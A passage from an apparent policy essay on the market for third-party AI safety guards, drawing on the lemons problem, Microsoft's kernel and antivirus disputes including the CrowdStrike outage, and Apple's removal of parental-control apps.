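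Finally, vendors depend on the developers they are meant to check. A testing company needs access to the models, and developers such as Anthropic decide which security firms may use the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes closer access for four outside organisations, with protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. A start-up may have another reason to soften its criticism of a developer, which could later offer to buy it. Customers would find it hard to tell if a vendor had softened a finding, though none of this proves that any has.

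### Why poor guards can drive out good ones

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970, in *The Market for "Lemons"*, what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example was used cars, but the reasoning also works for guards. Suppose a good guard costs $70,000 to supply and is worth $100,000 to a customer, while a poor one costs $20,000 and is worth $30,000. If half the guards for sale are good and customers can't tell which, a guard is worth on average

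0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $30,000 = $65,000

Nobody will pay more than that, so the makers of good guards lose $5,000 on each sale and leave the market. Customers then realise that only poor guards remain and pay at most $30,000. Each good guard would have been worth $30,000 more than it cost, and that gain is lost. At these prices, makers of good guards can stay only if at least four-sevenths of the guards (about 57%) are good to begin with.

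This problem may be worse for guards than for used cars. The buyer of a bad car finds out when it breaks down, but a request that gets past a guard usually leaves no sign. False refusals are easier to notice because customers and staff complain about them. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to reduce false refusals and delays, and a much weaker one to catch more attacks. Developers have the same incentives with their built-in safeguards, because customers can't see the miss rate on real traffic there either.

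Akerlof also described remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A vendor might promise to compensate customers for certain failures, though they would have to agree on what counts as a failure. The purchases by security firms could make brand names a better remedy, since Check Point has more to lose from a bad guard than a start-up with one product. But a large firm can hide a weak guard inside a suite that customers buy for other reasons.

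Public testing would address the problem by letting customers see the quality of a guard, and even an imperfect test would help. Suppose half of all guards are good, and good guards pass the test 90% of the time while poor ones pass 20% of the time. About 82% of the guards that pass will then be good, so customers should be willing to pay about $87,000 for one that has passed, which is enough for makers of good guards to cover their costs.

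A weak certificate could keep good makers in business and make customers more confident while still rewarding vendors for cutting corners. Guards that fail this test would sell for about $38,000, because a few of them are good. A good maker would earn about $12,000 per guard on average, while one that cut corners and hoped to pass would earn about $28,000. With a more accurate test, which good guards passed 95% of the time and poor ones only 5%, the good maker would earn about $23,000 and the one that cut corners about $17,000.

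A test is likely to distinguish good guards from bad ones only if vendors can't prepare for the exact attacks it uses. Once a tester publishes its attacks, vendors can train their guards to recognise them, so the tester has to keep some secret and replace them regularly. It also has to report false refusals, or a guard that blocks everything would get the best score. The *BELLS-O* comparison is close to what customers need, but somebody has to pay to keep it up to date. A single customer has little reason to pay for results that its competitors can read for free, and if the vendors pay, they will have some influence over the tester.

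## Windows and antivirus software: from the 2006 kernel dispute to the CrowdStrike outage

Windows users have been choosing between Microsoft's safeguards and other companies' for about twenty years. Microsoft makes the operating system, decides how much of it other companies' security products can access, and competes with those companies through its own antivirus software. A model developer that controls access to activations and also supplies safeguards is in much the same position.

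### Why antivirus firms wanted to be in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory, starts and stops programs, and connects software to hardware, and code that runs inside it can control everything on the machine. Ordinary programs such as browsers run in user mode, where they have to request memory and access to hardware from the kernel. A browser can crash without stopping the computer, but a crash in the kernel stops the whole machine.

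Security companies accept that risk and load drivers, pieces of software that extend the kernel. When someone downloads an invoice that contains a virus, Windows notifies the antivirus driver as it saves the file, and the driver can scan the file before anyone opens it. According to Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), drivers can also load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do, and they are hard to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights. Antivirus software in user mode is more exposed. The Windows security consultant Jeff Tang told Channel Dive that malware there "has the same opportunity to stop you" as you do to stop it.

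Some firms went further and changed the kernel itself, a practice called kernel patching. Windows keeps a table with the address of the code for each of its services, such as opening a file. A driver can replace one of those addresses with the address of its own code, which then receives every request for that service and controls the result. Seltzer (2006), in *Security, Hypocrisy and the Kernel Patching Spat*, points out that rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep in the system, use the same method, and that Sony's copy-protection software used it in 2005.

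### The dispute over Windows Vista

Microsoft decided to stop kernel patching in 64-bit Windows with a feature called PatchGuard, which checks whether anything has altered the kernel. It left PatchGuard out of the standard 32-bit versions, mainly because antivirus firms already relied on patching the kernel there.

The argument became public in September 2006, about two months before Windows Vista was due to reach businesses. Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006) reports both sides. Ben Fathi, who ran Microsoft's security technology unit, said Microsoft had never supported patching the kernel. He said patching made Windows less secure and less stable, and that the vendors' products broke whenever Microsoft changed the kernel. He refused to provide an off switch for PatchGuard, saying virus writers would be the first to use it. Symantec, the largest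 antivirus company, called PatchGuard "a good idea, but it shuts us out". It wanted the same access as Microsoft's own developers and documented interfaces, the agreed ways for one program to make requests of another.

McAfee, another big antivirus firm, bought a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reports that in it McAfee accused Microsoft of making users less secure by using its kernel access to lock out other vendors.

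The two companies also objected to the Windows Security Center, a panel that warned users when their firewall or antivirus software was missing or switched off. Symantec wanted its customers to see only its own panel. *Vista issues worry vendors* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) explains that users could turn Microsoft's panel off by hand but other firms' installers couldn't do it for them, and that some people thought an automatic switch would help hackers. Fathi suspected a commercial motive behind the objections, because the panel also led users to a page of competing products. Sophos, a British rival of Symantec, believed that Symantec's software for the test version of Vista was deliberately sending the panel false reports to prevent warnings, though the fault soon disappeared.

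Seltzer called most of the two companies' arguments "transparently false and self-serving". PatchGuard stopped them from patching the kernel while it ran, but they could still load drivers and watch programs start. For ordinary malware protection, he recommended filter drivers, a long-established type of driver that can inspect each file or network operation. Sophos said it didn't feel locked out. Conover, a Symantec researcher, also praised the design in *Assessment of Windows Vista Kernel-Mode Security*, which found "a dramatic reduction of its overall attack surface", along with some weaknesses that malware might exploit.

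Symantec and McAfee were plainly protecting their sales, but they had a point about Microsoft's incentives, because Microsoft had recently begun to sell security products itself. The European Commission also said it was concerned that Vista's design gave Microsoft's own security software an edge, and told the company that Vista had to comply with competition law. The Commission had fined Microsoft about €500 million in 2004 for using Windows to push aside rivals' software, according to CDRinfo's *Firms say Microsoft fails to keep EU bargain* (2006).

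In October Microsoft gave way on both points. It promised interfaces to the 64-bit kernel. According to a news report that Stratechery quotes, it also promised a way for security companies to disable parts of the Security Center when customers installed the companies' own panels. Accounts of the kernel promise differed. CDRinfo describes it as the same kind of access that rivals had in earlier versions, including a way around PatchGuard, but Softpedia quotes Adrien Robinson, a director in Microsoft's security unit, as ruling out any modification of the running kernel. On 18 October McAfee complained that it had received nothing about PatchGuard.

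Microsoft then released the first draft interfaces. In CRN's *Microsoft Releases Vista Kernel APIs To Rival Security Firms*, Fathi says the interfaces let outside software extend the kernel "without disabling or weakening" PatchGuard. Vendors had until the end of January 2007 to comment, and Digital Trends reports that Microsoft planned to release the final version with Vista's first service pack later that year. In Computerwoche's interview *Fathi on draft API release for PatchGuard*, Fathi insisted that partners had always been able to extend the kernel through documented interfaces and that Microsoft objected only to their modifying it.

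The settlement was reasonable because Microsoft kept PatchGuard and its rivals got a documented way to get what they needed. But John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, noted that Microsoft had done nothing until the EU spoke up. A model developer that can safely give outside vendors more access may likewise see no reason to do so until a regulator or a large customer asks.

### Microsoft's antivirus becomes a serious rival

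In 2006 Microsoft's Defender dealt only with spyware, and its fuller security service, OneCare, was a separate product. By the end of 2009 Microsoft was offering a free antivirus program, Security Essentials, and later built antivirus protection into Windows under the Defender name. In 2017 Microsoft promised that every Windows 10 device would always have protection, though it said many customers still used a partner's product instead.

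Security software that comes with an operating system protects people who would never buy any, but only if they leave it on. Microsoft surveyed about 7,200 people in the United States, Germany and Japan, with results reported in slides for a Virus Bulletin conference (Batchelder, 2015). When asked what had made them turn off or remove security software, or would make them do so, 47% said it slowed their device, 42% said it missed malware and 27% said it gave too many false alarms. Microsoft can tune both Defender and Windows to address speed, the most common complaint.

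As Defender improved, rivals complained again. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, filed antitrust complaints in 2017 alleging that Microsoft favoured Defender over other products (Redmond Channel Partner, 2017). By 2025 Defender had a much larger share of the market. CRN's *Microsoft Says It Is ‘Committed To Ensuring A Level Playing Field’* describes worries among executives at other security companies, and Microsoft's reply that it gives them interfaces, documentation and early access to Windows changes.

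In 2006, Fathi said that Microsoft made "zero money" from securing Windows. That no longer fairly describes its position. According to a post on Microsoft's own blog, *IDC MarketScape names Microsoft a Leader* (Lefferts, 2026), the research firm IDC named Microsoft a leader in protecting large companies' computers in October 2026. An owner that earns money from its safeguard has more reason to make it good, but also to make its rivals' products work less well.

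### How independent laboratories compare the products

Buyers can use independent tests to check how well Microsoft's and its rivals' products work. Laboratories such as AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria install each product on identical Windows machines, expose them all to the same new malware and check which machines become infected. They also open harmless programs and websites to count false alarms, and time everyday tasks such as copying files. AV-TEST gives up to six points each for protection, performance and usability. False alarms lower the usability score, so a product that blocks everything can't get full marks.

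Testing laboratories put Defender through the same tests as paid products, so a small business can see whether a paid product would catch anything that Defender misses and how much it would slow the business's computers. Vendors pay to take part in many of these tests, so the laboratories have conflicts of interest. But they test all the products against the same malware on the same day, and any vendor can complain publicly about an unfair test.

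Microsoft said in 2017 that Defender had detected over 99% of attacks in recent real-world testing. Testing laboratories publish new results several times a year, and these are better evidence for a buyer today than an old claim from the seller. IDC's ranking can't replace those results, because its analysts assess a company's products and strategy and don't count infected machines.

When several products score this well, small differences between them mean little. Suppose a laboratory tests 400 pieces of malware, and Defender misses four while a paid product misses two. The paid product has half the miss rate, but a gap of two samples could easily be luck. Given this result, Defender's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. A buyer can learn from such a test that both products are good, but not which is better, and might then sensibly choose on price, speed or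 false alarms.

The industry has also agreed on some rules for testing. Virus Bulletin, which tests products and reports on the industry, has announced that it will run all its email security tests under a framework from AMTSO, an association that sets standards for testing security software.

### When security software causes the problem

Security software can also make a computer less safe. It has to open malicious files, often with more privileges than any other program on the machine. According to Batchelder's slides, some third-party products also relied on undocumented parts of Windows and sometimes blocked system updates as a result, leaving open any security holes those updates would have closed. Microsoft competes with the products it was criticising, but its engineers would have seen which updates failed.

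Microsoft's own product has flaws too. Defender loads a driver at startup to remove stubborn malware, and in August 2026 researchers at Check Point, which sells rival security products, showed how to misuse it. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender’s own driver* (2026) explains that an attacker could use the driver to delete files and change settings with full kernel privileges, and could even remove parts of Defender before they start. Microsoft did not treat the problem as urgent, because the attacker needs administrator rights first. Nobody had seen the technique in real attacks. But the driver comes with Defender and works on every version of Windows from 7 to 11, so an attacker can expect to find it on almost any Windows machine.

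A month later, *Microsoft Defender Falls Into a Patch-and-Bypass Cycle* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a series of Defender flaws in which a researcher reported a way around Microsoft's latest fix. Evidently, a company that owns the platform can still make mistakes in the safeguard.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The most damaging failure came from CrowdStrike, an outside vendor, and involved no attacker. CrowdStrike's product Falcon monitors companies' computers for signs of a break-in. Its main driver is a file system filter driver, the kind Seltzer had recommended in 2006. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon content updates, which are files that change what it checks for without replacing the driver.

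On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out an update that changed how Falcon handled named pipes, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. After loading the new file, the driver tried to read from an invalid memory address. Microsoft's analysis of the crash reports shows that the driver checked whether the address was blank, but that check did not catch an address that was filled in and wrong. Because the driver ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows itself, whereas a user-mode program would have crashed alone and could have restarted. Falcon loads as Windows starts, so many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

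The failure hit 8.5 million computers. Armangau (2024), in *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*, describes grounded flights, shops that couldn't take card payments and hospitals that cancelled operations. Channel Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

Microsoft requires outside companies to put their drivers through a series of tests before it signs them. Those tests offer limited protection if a content file that arrives months later can crash a driver that passed. Tony Anscombe of the Slovak security company ESET told Channel Dive that the severity of the outage would probably have been very different if Falcon had run in user mode.

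A slower release would also have helped. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates in stages and watch for trouble. The same rule would make sense for AI guards, because a faulty update could block every request to a hospital's assistant or let every attack through, even though it can't crash a customer's computers the way CrowdStrike's did.

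### Whether a 2009 promise kept the kernel open

Three days after the outage, a Microsoft spokesperson suggested to American reporters that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission was to blame because it "gives makers of security software the same level of access to Windows". If that were right, a competition remedy would have helped cause a worldwide failure.

The agreement only partly supports this claim. Microsoft signed the undertaking on 16 December 2009 to settle the Commission's competition concerns (Microsoft, 2009). Most of it deals with Office, email and web standards. One paragraph covers security software, and Microsoft had said in October that it was adding such a clause in response to feedback from security vendors (Microsoft, 2009). The paragraph requires Microsoft to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products use and make them available to outside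 security products. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft may instead give it to vendors privately, free of royalties and on fair terms.

The undertaking never mentions the kernel. It entitled rivals to use the same interfaces as Microsoft's own antivirus. If Defender relied on an interface that reported every new program from inside the kernel, rivals were entitled to use it too. But the paragraph would not have prevented Microsoft from moving Defender into user mode and closing that interface to everyone, including itself.

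Microsoft acknowledged in its analysis of the outage that its own security products still used kernel drivers in 2024. So the spokesperson was right that Microsoft couldn't simply have barred CrowdStrike from the kernel. But Microsoft had fifteen years to design a safer arrangement for everyone. It could also have ended the undertaking at any time from December 2019 by giving a year's notice, though the spokesperson still described it in the present tense in 2024.

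The Commission rejected the accusation. It told Armangau that Microsoft was free to adapt its security to new threats within competition law, and that the company had not raised security concerns with the Commission before or after the outage. The Commission was still rejecting the accusation in September, according to Crofts and Hirst (2024).

The Internet Governance Project (2024) is more sympathetic to Microsoft, arguing that public policy contributed to the outage because pressure from regulators led Microsoft to build kernel-level interfaces for its rivals. Its account confuses two episodes. It says Microsoft opened up a soon-to-be-launched Vista in 2009, when Vista had already been on sale for nearly three years. The Commission's pressure may well have made Microsoft slower to restrict rivals later, but it didn't create the kernel access that CrowdStrike used. Filter drivers were already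 an established part of Windows in 2006, and PatchGuard had never blocked them. Even if Microsoft had won the Vista dispute outright, Falcon could still have run the same kind of driver.

Equal access is a fairly good competition remedy because it lets the platform's owner choose the safest design, as long as it accepts the same design for its own product. But rivals are entitled only to what the owner's product uses, so a vendor whose better idea needs a different signal has no right to that signal. The owner can also move a protection out of its security product and into the platform itself, where the rule may not apply.

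### Moving security products out of the kernel

Four months after the outage, Microsoft launched the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which aims, among other things, to let security products run in user mode. Vendors had reservations from the start. After meeting with them, Microsoft published their statements in *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), where ESET supported changes that improved stability but called it "imperative" that kernel access remain an option. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced that selected vendors would receive a private preview of the new system in July 2025.

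The finished system, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. As Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains, Windows itself monitors kernel activity and reports relevant events to the security product, which runs in user mode and can tell Windows to block them. The first release covers files, running programs, the registry (the database of Windows settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of the system's internal resources. Microsoft doesn't list network traffic, which many vendors also monitor from the kernel. If a security product or one of its rules causes trouble at startup, Windows has ways to recover.

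Eight companies have announced products that use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos expect to release theirs by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI expect to follow in the first half of 2027. Microsoft plans a preview version of Defender for early 2027.

Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, reports that security products will move only partly out of the kernel. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, and it argues in its *Tech Analysis* that a product needs kernel access to protect a computer early in startup. Anscombe thinks the most likely outcome is that some security software stays in the kernel while other programs run in user mode.

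The vendors have technical reasons for caution. Before the release, the Windows expert Pavel Yosifovich told Channel Dive that a driver can stop a malicious program before it does anything, while user-mode software is notified only after the program has started. A short-lived program might do its damage in that gap. The new platform can block events, which should solve at least part of this problem if it works quickly enough. Checks take longer from user mode, and Anscombe fears that customers who notice a slowdown will turn protections off. The 47% figure in Microsoft's own survey suggests that he is right to worry.

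Tampering may be the hardest problem. Criminals already use "EDR killers", programs designed to disable endpoint detection and response (EDR) products such as Falcon. A security product that moves to user mode loses the kernel's protection against them. Windows can protect selected programs from interference, even by someone with administrator rights, so vendors will depend on Microsoft to make that protection strong enough.

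Microsoft, which competes with these vendors, now also decides which events their products can see and how fast the reports arrive. It asked vendors which features they needed and changed the interfaces in response, and one of its executives says in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that participation has to be "equal and transparent". Sophos has praised Microsoft's fairness. But of the roughly 100 companies in Microsoft's partner programme, only about a dozen worked closely on the change, and they had to sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders have a limited view of how equal the process was.

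Customers could judge Microsoft's fairness by whether it removes as much of Defender's code from the kernel as rivals remove of theirs. Microsoft has not forced any rival out of the kernel so far. If it closes the kernel to outside security products but keeps Defender's drivers there, rivals will have a much stronger case than Symantec did when it made the same complaint in 2006.

### Where AI models differ

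Access to a model's activations resembles kernel access in that a probe gets information that never appears in the model's text, just as a driver can monitor actions that a program never shows the user. In both cases the platform's owner controls access and may compete with those who want it. The risks differ, because a faulty driver can crash the machine, while exported activations could leak customers' text or help a rival copy the model.

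Microsoft's new platform resembles an arrangement in which a model developer runs a vendor's probe on its own servers. Microsoft keeps control of the sensitive code, passes on selected events and lets the vendor decide what to block. In both cases the vendor has to trust the owner of the platform or model to pass on everything relevant promptly.

A rule like the 2009 undertaking would require a developer to offer outside vendors any signal that its own safeguards use. It would be hard to decide what counts as a safeguard. Microsoft's duty covered the interfaces used by its separate security products, not defences built into Windows, such as PatchGuard. Anthropic's classifiers are part of Claude, and Anthropic could argue that they are more like PatchGuard than like a separate product such as Defender. Unless the rule explicitly covered built-in safeguards, it might not give vendors access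 to any signals.

Antivirus buyers also have good tests, which matter at least as much as access. A laboratory can copy a malicious file, run it against twenty products and see which machines end up infected. Companies can share such files without revealing much about the victims. Microsoft gives approved vendors, including some competitors, security information before publishing it so that they can prepare protections. These vendors must sign a non-disclosure agreement, show that they can keep the data safe and agree not to sell attack tools.

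Jailbreaks are harder to collect and share than malware. A prompt that works on one model may fail on another, or work only once in ten tries on the same model. The conversations often contain private information, and a successful jailbreak about biological weapons is too dangerous to share. Testers also have more trouble deciding what counts as a failure. A program that encrypts a hospital's files and demands a ransom is malware on any computer, but a question about fatal doses may come from a pharmacist or from someone planning to poison a person. Antivirus firms have some ambiguous cases too, such as remote-control tools that both technicians and thieves use, but such cases are a large part of what AI guards have to handle.

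If a regulator gave vendors access to activations, they would probably build more guards, and some might be better than the developers' own. Buyers would still have trouble telling which ones were better. Windows users can safely rely on free built-in protection, or decide to pay for another product, largely because independent testers have checked both.

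## Apple and parental-control apps: a platform that competes with the tools it polices

For years, iPhone owners could install only apps that Apple had approved. In 2018 and 2019, Apple removed or restricted parental-control apps that did much the same job as a feature it had just launched. Apple said the apps put children's privacy at risk. That concern had merit, so the case is a good test of how far to trust a company's safety reasons when it benefits from acting on them.

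### What app review lets Apple decide

Before an app or update reaches the App Store, Apple checks it against guidelines, a process called app review. In written answers in the House Judiciary Committee's *Online Platforms and Market Power Part 6* (2020), Apple said that it reviewed about 100,000 submissions a week, most within 24 hours, and rejected about 40%. Many of the rejected apps had bugs or would have compromised users' privacy or security. Like a model developer's built-in safeguards, app review protects people who would not check for themselves.

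Apple also cited figures from Nokia, which attributed 0.85% of malware infections in 2018 to iPhones and 47.15% to Android devices. There are far more Android devices than iPhones, and the two systems differ in many other ways, so these figures are weak evidence of how much app review itself contributes.

The guidelines cover much more than security, including payments, content and copying other apps, and Apple can add new rules at any time. In the introduction, Apple warned developers that it would reject anything "over the line" and would know it when it saw it. A report by the majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee, also from 2020, quotes an Apple employee who wrote that one rejection "still isn't obvious to people inside the company". Apple allowed no other store, so a developer it turned down had no other way to reach iPhone users.

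The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, pointed out in a study of mobile phones that Apple and Google set the rules for competition between app developers while making apps that compete with theirs.

### The removals

Apple added Screen Time to the iPhone's operating system in September 2018 with the release of iOS 12. It shows people how long they spend on each app and lets parents set limits or block apps on a child's phone. Several companies had sold apps with similar features for years.

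Apple had removed one of them, Freedom, the month before. In 2018 it also told Kaspersky that Safe Kids, which had been in the store for nearly three years, broke the guidelines. According to Kaspersky (2019), complying would have meant dropping two main features. One stopped children from opening apps meant for older users, and the other hid the phone's browsers so that children had to use Kaspersky's filtered one. *Apple's Crackdown on Parental Control Apps* (Reisinger, 2019) recounts that in January 2019 Apple asked Mobicip, another maker of these apps, to remove features but didn't say which ones, even when Mobicip asked. Apple later removed the app.

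OurPact, the most popular of the group, disappeared from the store in February. Its chief executive said Apple gave "no warning", and the competition news service CPI reports that the iPhone app had brought in 80% of the company's revenue.

An April analysis by The New York Times and the data firm Sensor Tower found that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded parental-control apps within a year, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Third-Party Parental Control Apps for iOS Devices Are Being Restricted*. Some accounts, including Reisinger's, overstated this as 11 removals, though some of the apps stayed in the store after losing features.

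Kaspersky complained to Russia's competition authority on 19 March 2019. Qustodio and Kidslox, two of the most popular parental-control apps, complained to the European Commission in April. They alleged that Apple had switched Screen Time on by default and let it use phone functions that Apple denied to their apps.

### Apple's security argument

Many of the apps used mobile device management (MDM), which companies normally use to control their employees' phones. Once the phone's owner installs an MDM profile, a remote server can change settings and block apps. Apple's *The facts about parental control apps* (2019) says MDM gives an outside company access to a phone's location, app use, email accounts, camera permissions and browsing history, and that hackers could misuse this access. A parental-control firm with a million customers would have such access to a million children's phones, and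 a single break-in at the firm could expose them all. Like PatchGuard, the restriction had a real security purpose.

Apple also disputed the charge about timing, saying it began looking into this use of MDM in early 2017 and changed its guidelines in the middle of that year, more than a year before it released Screen Time. It gave developers 30 days to fix their apps, and several did. It left some competing apps in the store, including Verizon's. An Apple spokeswoman quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple continues crack down on third-party screen time apps* denied any connection with Screen Time's debut.

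But if MDM was so dangerous, Apple had been slow to act. According to the Times, it had approved hundreds of updates to these apps over several years. It could hardly have missed what they were doing, because Apple alone issues the certificates for MDM servers and relays every MDM command to the phone, as 9to5Mac notes. Developers of the removed apps complained that other apps with MDM were still in the store. One told Apple that it had spent more than $200,000 building its app and another $30,000 fixing the problem Apple identified, only to hear that Apple would no longer support parental-control apps.

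Apple's explanation also didn't fit every app. Kaspersky says its Safe Kids app never used MDM, only configuration profiles, which are files that change a phone's settings. Apple's April 2019 statement doesn't mention configuration profiles.

Apple may have had an innocent reason to wait for Screen Time before enforcing its rule against MDM. Until then, a ban would have left many parents with no good way to limit a child's phone. Once Apple had a safer alternative, a ban would harm families less. But the same reasoning should have led Apple to offer that alternative to the companies whose method it was banning. Qustodio's co-founder asked for this in MacRumors' *Parental Control App Developers Urge Apple to Make Screen Time APIs Available* (2019).

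Apple's internal emails don't establish whether it removed the apps to protect children's privacy or to limit competition. A marketing vice president replied to an email linking to the Times report, "This is quite incriminating. Is it true?" Apple's communications team later asked Tim Cook, the chief executive, to approve a "narrative" that the removals were about children's privacy and had nothing to do with competition. Both emails look bad, but the first shows only that one executive didn't know whether the report was true, and a communications team would draft the same message if the privacy explanation were true. The testimony of Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run app review, is more damaging. He told the committee's staff that senior executives would find pretexts to remove apps, particularly those that competed with Apple's services. But he was describing Apple's general practices,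 and the staff report doesn't cite him on these removals.

### Apple lets the apps back in

On 3 June 2019 Apple changed the guidelines to allow MDM in parental-control apps "in limited cases". Developers had to apply for permission and promise not to sell users' data or disclose it to anyone else. Apple's *Submitting a Capability Request for Apps Using MDM* (2019) adds that they must reapply every year. The House staff report says Apple reinstated many of the apps on the day news broke of a possible antitrust investigation by the US Department of Justice.

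The remedy is the strongest evidence against Apple. If a promise about data was enough to make the apps acceptable in June 2019, Apple could have asked for that promise in 2018 and avoided the removals. One developer said the new policy led to "really nothing much changing" in the technology. Apple could also have started the yearly review in 2018, even if that review adds a check that a promise alone wouldn't.

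Apple's *Updates to the App Store Review Guidelines* (2019) barred children's apps from including other companies' analytics software, which developers use to see how people use an app and where it fails. Keeping such software away from children is sensible, but Kaspersky said it wanted to collect data only from the parent's phone, with consent, and that Apple offered no substitute. Kaspersky argued that the ban would give Apple's Screen Time an advantage.

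In August 2020 Russia's Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS) ruled for Kaspersky against Apple. FAS Russia's *FAS found Apple abusing its dominant position in the mobile apps market* (2020) says Apple controlled 100% of app distribution on the iPhone and had restricted parental-control apps since October 2018, around the time it released Screen Time. FAS Russia's *Ruling and remedies on the case No.110110-242019 against Apple Inc* (2020) ordered Apple to give up its right to reject apps that met all its requirements, to stop favouring its own apps and to let developers keep the important features of their parental-control apps. Wolters Kluwer's *Apple Inc. vs Russian antitrust authorities* says Apple challenged the order in court. iClarified reports that FAS later fined Apple about 906 million roubles ($12 million).

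Kaspersky is a Russian company, so a Russian regulator might have been inclined to help it. The House staff, who had no such reason, reached much the same conclusion two months later. They called the episode a clear example of Apple using privacy "as a sword to exclude rivals" and a shield against complaints.

### A safer interface for rivals

Apple opened Screen Time to other companies in 2021. Apple's *Meet the Screen Time API* (2021) describes tools that do most of what the apps had needed MDM for. They work in four steps:

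1. A parent approves the app, and after that the child can't remove it without the parent's consent.
2. The parent picks apps and websites from a list that the phone displays. The parental-control app receives only a token for each choice, a code that stands for the game or website without naming it.
3. The app tells the phone when to act, for example after 30 minutes' use of a particular token.
4. When that happens, the phone runs a small part of the app's code, which can block the token.

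An app company can therefore stop a child playing a game after half an hour without learning which game it was. Apple said the usage data would be invisible outside the device, so a break-in at the app company would reveal far less than with MDM. The design shows that privacy and competition didn't have to conflict here. Opal, a screen-time app built on these tools, had over five million installs by the end of 2024, but Opal (2024) also lists faults the company had reported to Apple.

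Apple still requires developers to request permission before they submit an app that uses the tools. In the summer of 2026 a few developers complained in Apple's *Screen Time* forum that their reviews had stalled after an automated message about this permission. A few posts can't show whether Apple treats its competitors worse than other developers, but each delay costs a small company sales, and Apple's own Screen Time doesn't face the same wait.

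### How a true reason can favour the platform

Apple could have been right about the safety risk of every app it removed and still have favored its own products. Suppose ten apps use equally risky technology, and five of them compete with something Apple makes. If Apple enforces its rule only against those five, it can give an accurate safety reason each time. To find the bias, someone would have to compare the removed apps with the five that stayed, because examining a single removal wouldn't reveal it.

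Suppose an investigator initially thinks Apple was equally likely to have acted for safety or to help Screen Time. Apple's warning about the dangers of MDM shouldn't change that estimate, because the dangers were real and Apple would have cited them in either case. Now suppose the investigator learns that Apple left alone several MDM apps that didn't compete with it. If a platform acting for safety would do that 20% of the time, through oversight, and one acting against its rivals would do it 60% of the time, the probability that Apple acted to help Screen Time rises to 75%. Careless enforcement would better explain the survival of apps that did compete with Screen Time, and some of those did survive, which counts in Apple's favour.

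Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two motives:

| Evidence | What a platform acting for safety would do | What happened in 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for its own product | Accept limits that cost it something too | The ban on MDM cost Screen Time nothing |
| Similar apps | Give all of them the same deadline | Developers said other MDM apps stayed in the store |
| Notice | Name the fault and allow time to fix it | Apple says it gave 30 days; OurPact reports no warning, and Mobicip no list of features |
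| Appeal | Let someone outside the competing business decide | Developers wrote to Apple, then turned to regulators and the press |
| A safe interface | Offer one when it closes the risky method | Apple offered one nearly three years after Screen Time |

Applying the same rule to everyone may not be enough, as the first row shows. Apple could ban MDM for everyone, including itself, without affecting Screen Time, which comes with the operating system and doesn't need MDM. A fairer rule would cover what an app can do, whatever method it uses. Germany's competition authority applied a similar test to Apple's rules on tracking. 150sec reports that the authority found differences between the consent requests for Apple's own services and those for other companies' apps, and that Apple is changing its rules.

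Apple's three-year delay in offering a safe interface is probably the best evidence of its motives. Part of the delay may have been due to engineering, since it takes time to turn an internal tool into something outside developers can use safely. But a platform that only wants to remove a danger has good reason to start that work early, while one that wants to remove its rivals does not.

The delay also hurt parents. Some wrote to Apple that Screen Time was more complicated than the apps they had lost. Apple redesigned it in 2026, and The Next Web's *Apple previews its biggest parental controls update in years* describes the old version as a dense settings menu that many parents found hard to use. Apple might have fixed Screen Time sooner if it had faced stronger competition.

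### Separating security from control of the market

A regulator can avoid arguing about motives by specifying what a platform may do in the name of security. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which Apple has had to obey since March 2024, takes this approach. Article 6(4) requires Apple to let people install apps and app stores from elsewhere. Article 6(7) requires it to give other companies access, free of charge, to the same phone features that its own products use. Both articles let Apple protect the integrity of the phone, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and Apple has to justify them.

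In 2019 developers had to convince Apple that their apps were safe enough, but under the Act Apple would have to explain why it needed to remove an app and why a promise about data would not have been enough. The Act also covers much more than the security clause in Microsoft's 2009 undertaking, which dealt only with the interfaces that Microsoft's own security products used.

Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* says people there can install apps from other marketplaces or approved developers' websites, provided that Apple has notarized them. Notarization is a narrower version of app review, with automated scans and a human check for malware, privacy risks and apps that don't do what they claim. Apple can't use it to reject an app for its subject matter or how it charges customers. Apple therefore keeps the security part of app review but loses much of the part that gives it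 market power.

The separation isn't complete, because Apple also handles requests for access to the phone's features. Apple's *Requesting interoperability with iOS and iPadOS in the European Union* sets out three phases, and in the first, Apple judges whether a request falls under the Act. Apple is therefore the first to rule on requests it might lose from, though the Commission can step in. In Britain, Apple has given the regulator commitments on app review, ranking, its use of developers' data and requests for access. The CMA's *Apple's mobile platform* lists these commitments as final since April 2026.

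Some interoperability requests look risky. MacRumors' *Apple Warns of Privacy Risks in EU's DMA Interoperability Requirements* (2024) reports that Meta had made 15 requests, and that Apple said they could let Meta's apps see people's messages, photos, calls and passwords. Meta makes its money from advertising based on personal data, so the worry is reasonable, but Apple also competes with Meta, for example in messaging. A regulator can usefully ask whether Apple could meet a request with a narrower form of access, as it did with the tokens.

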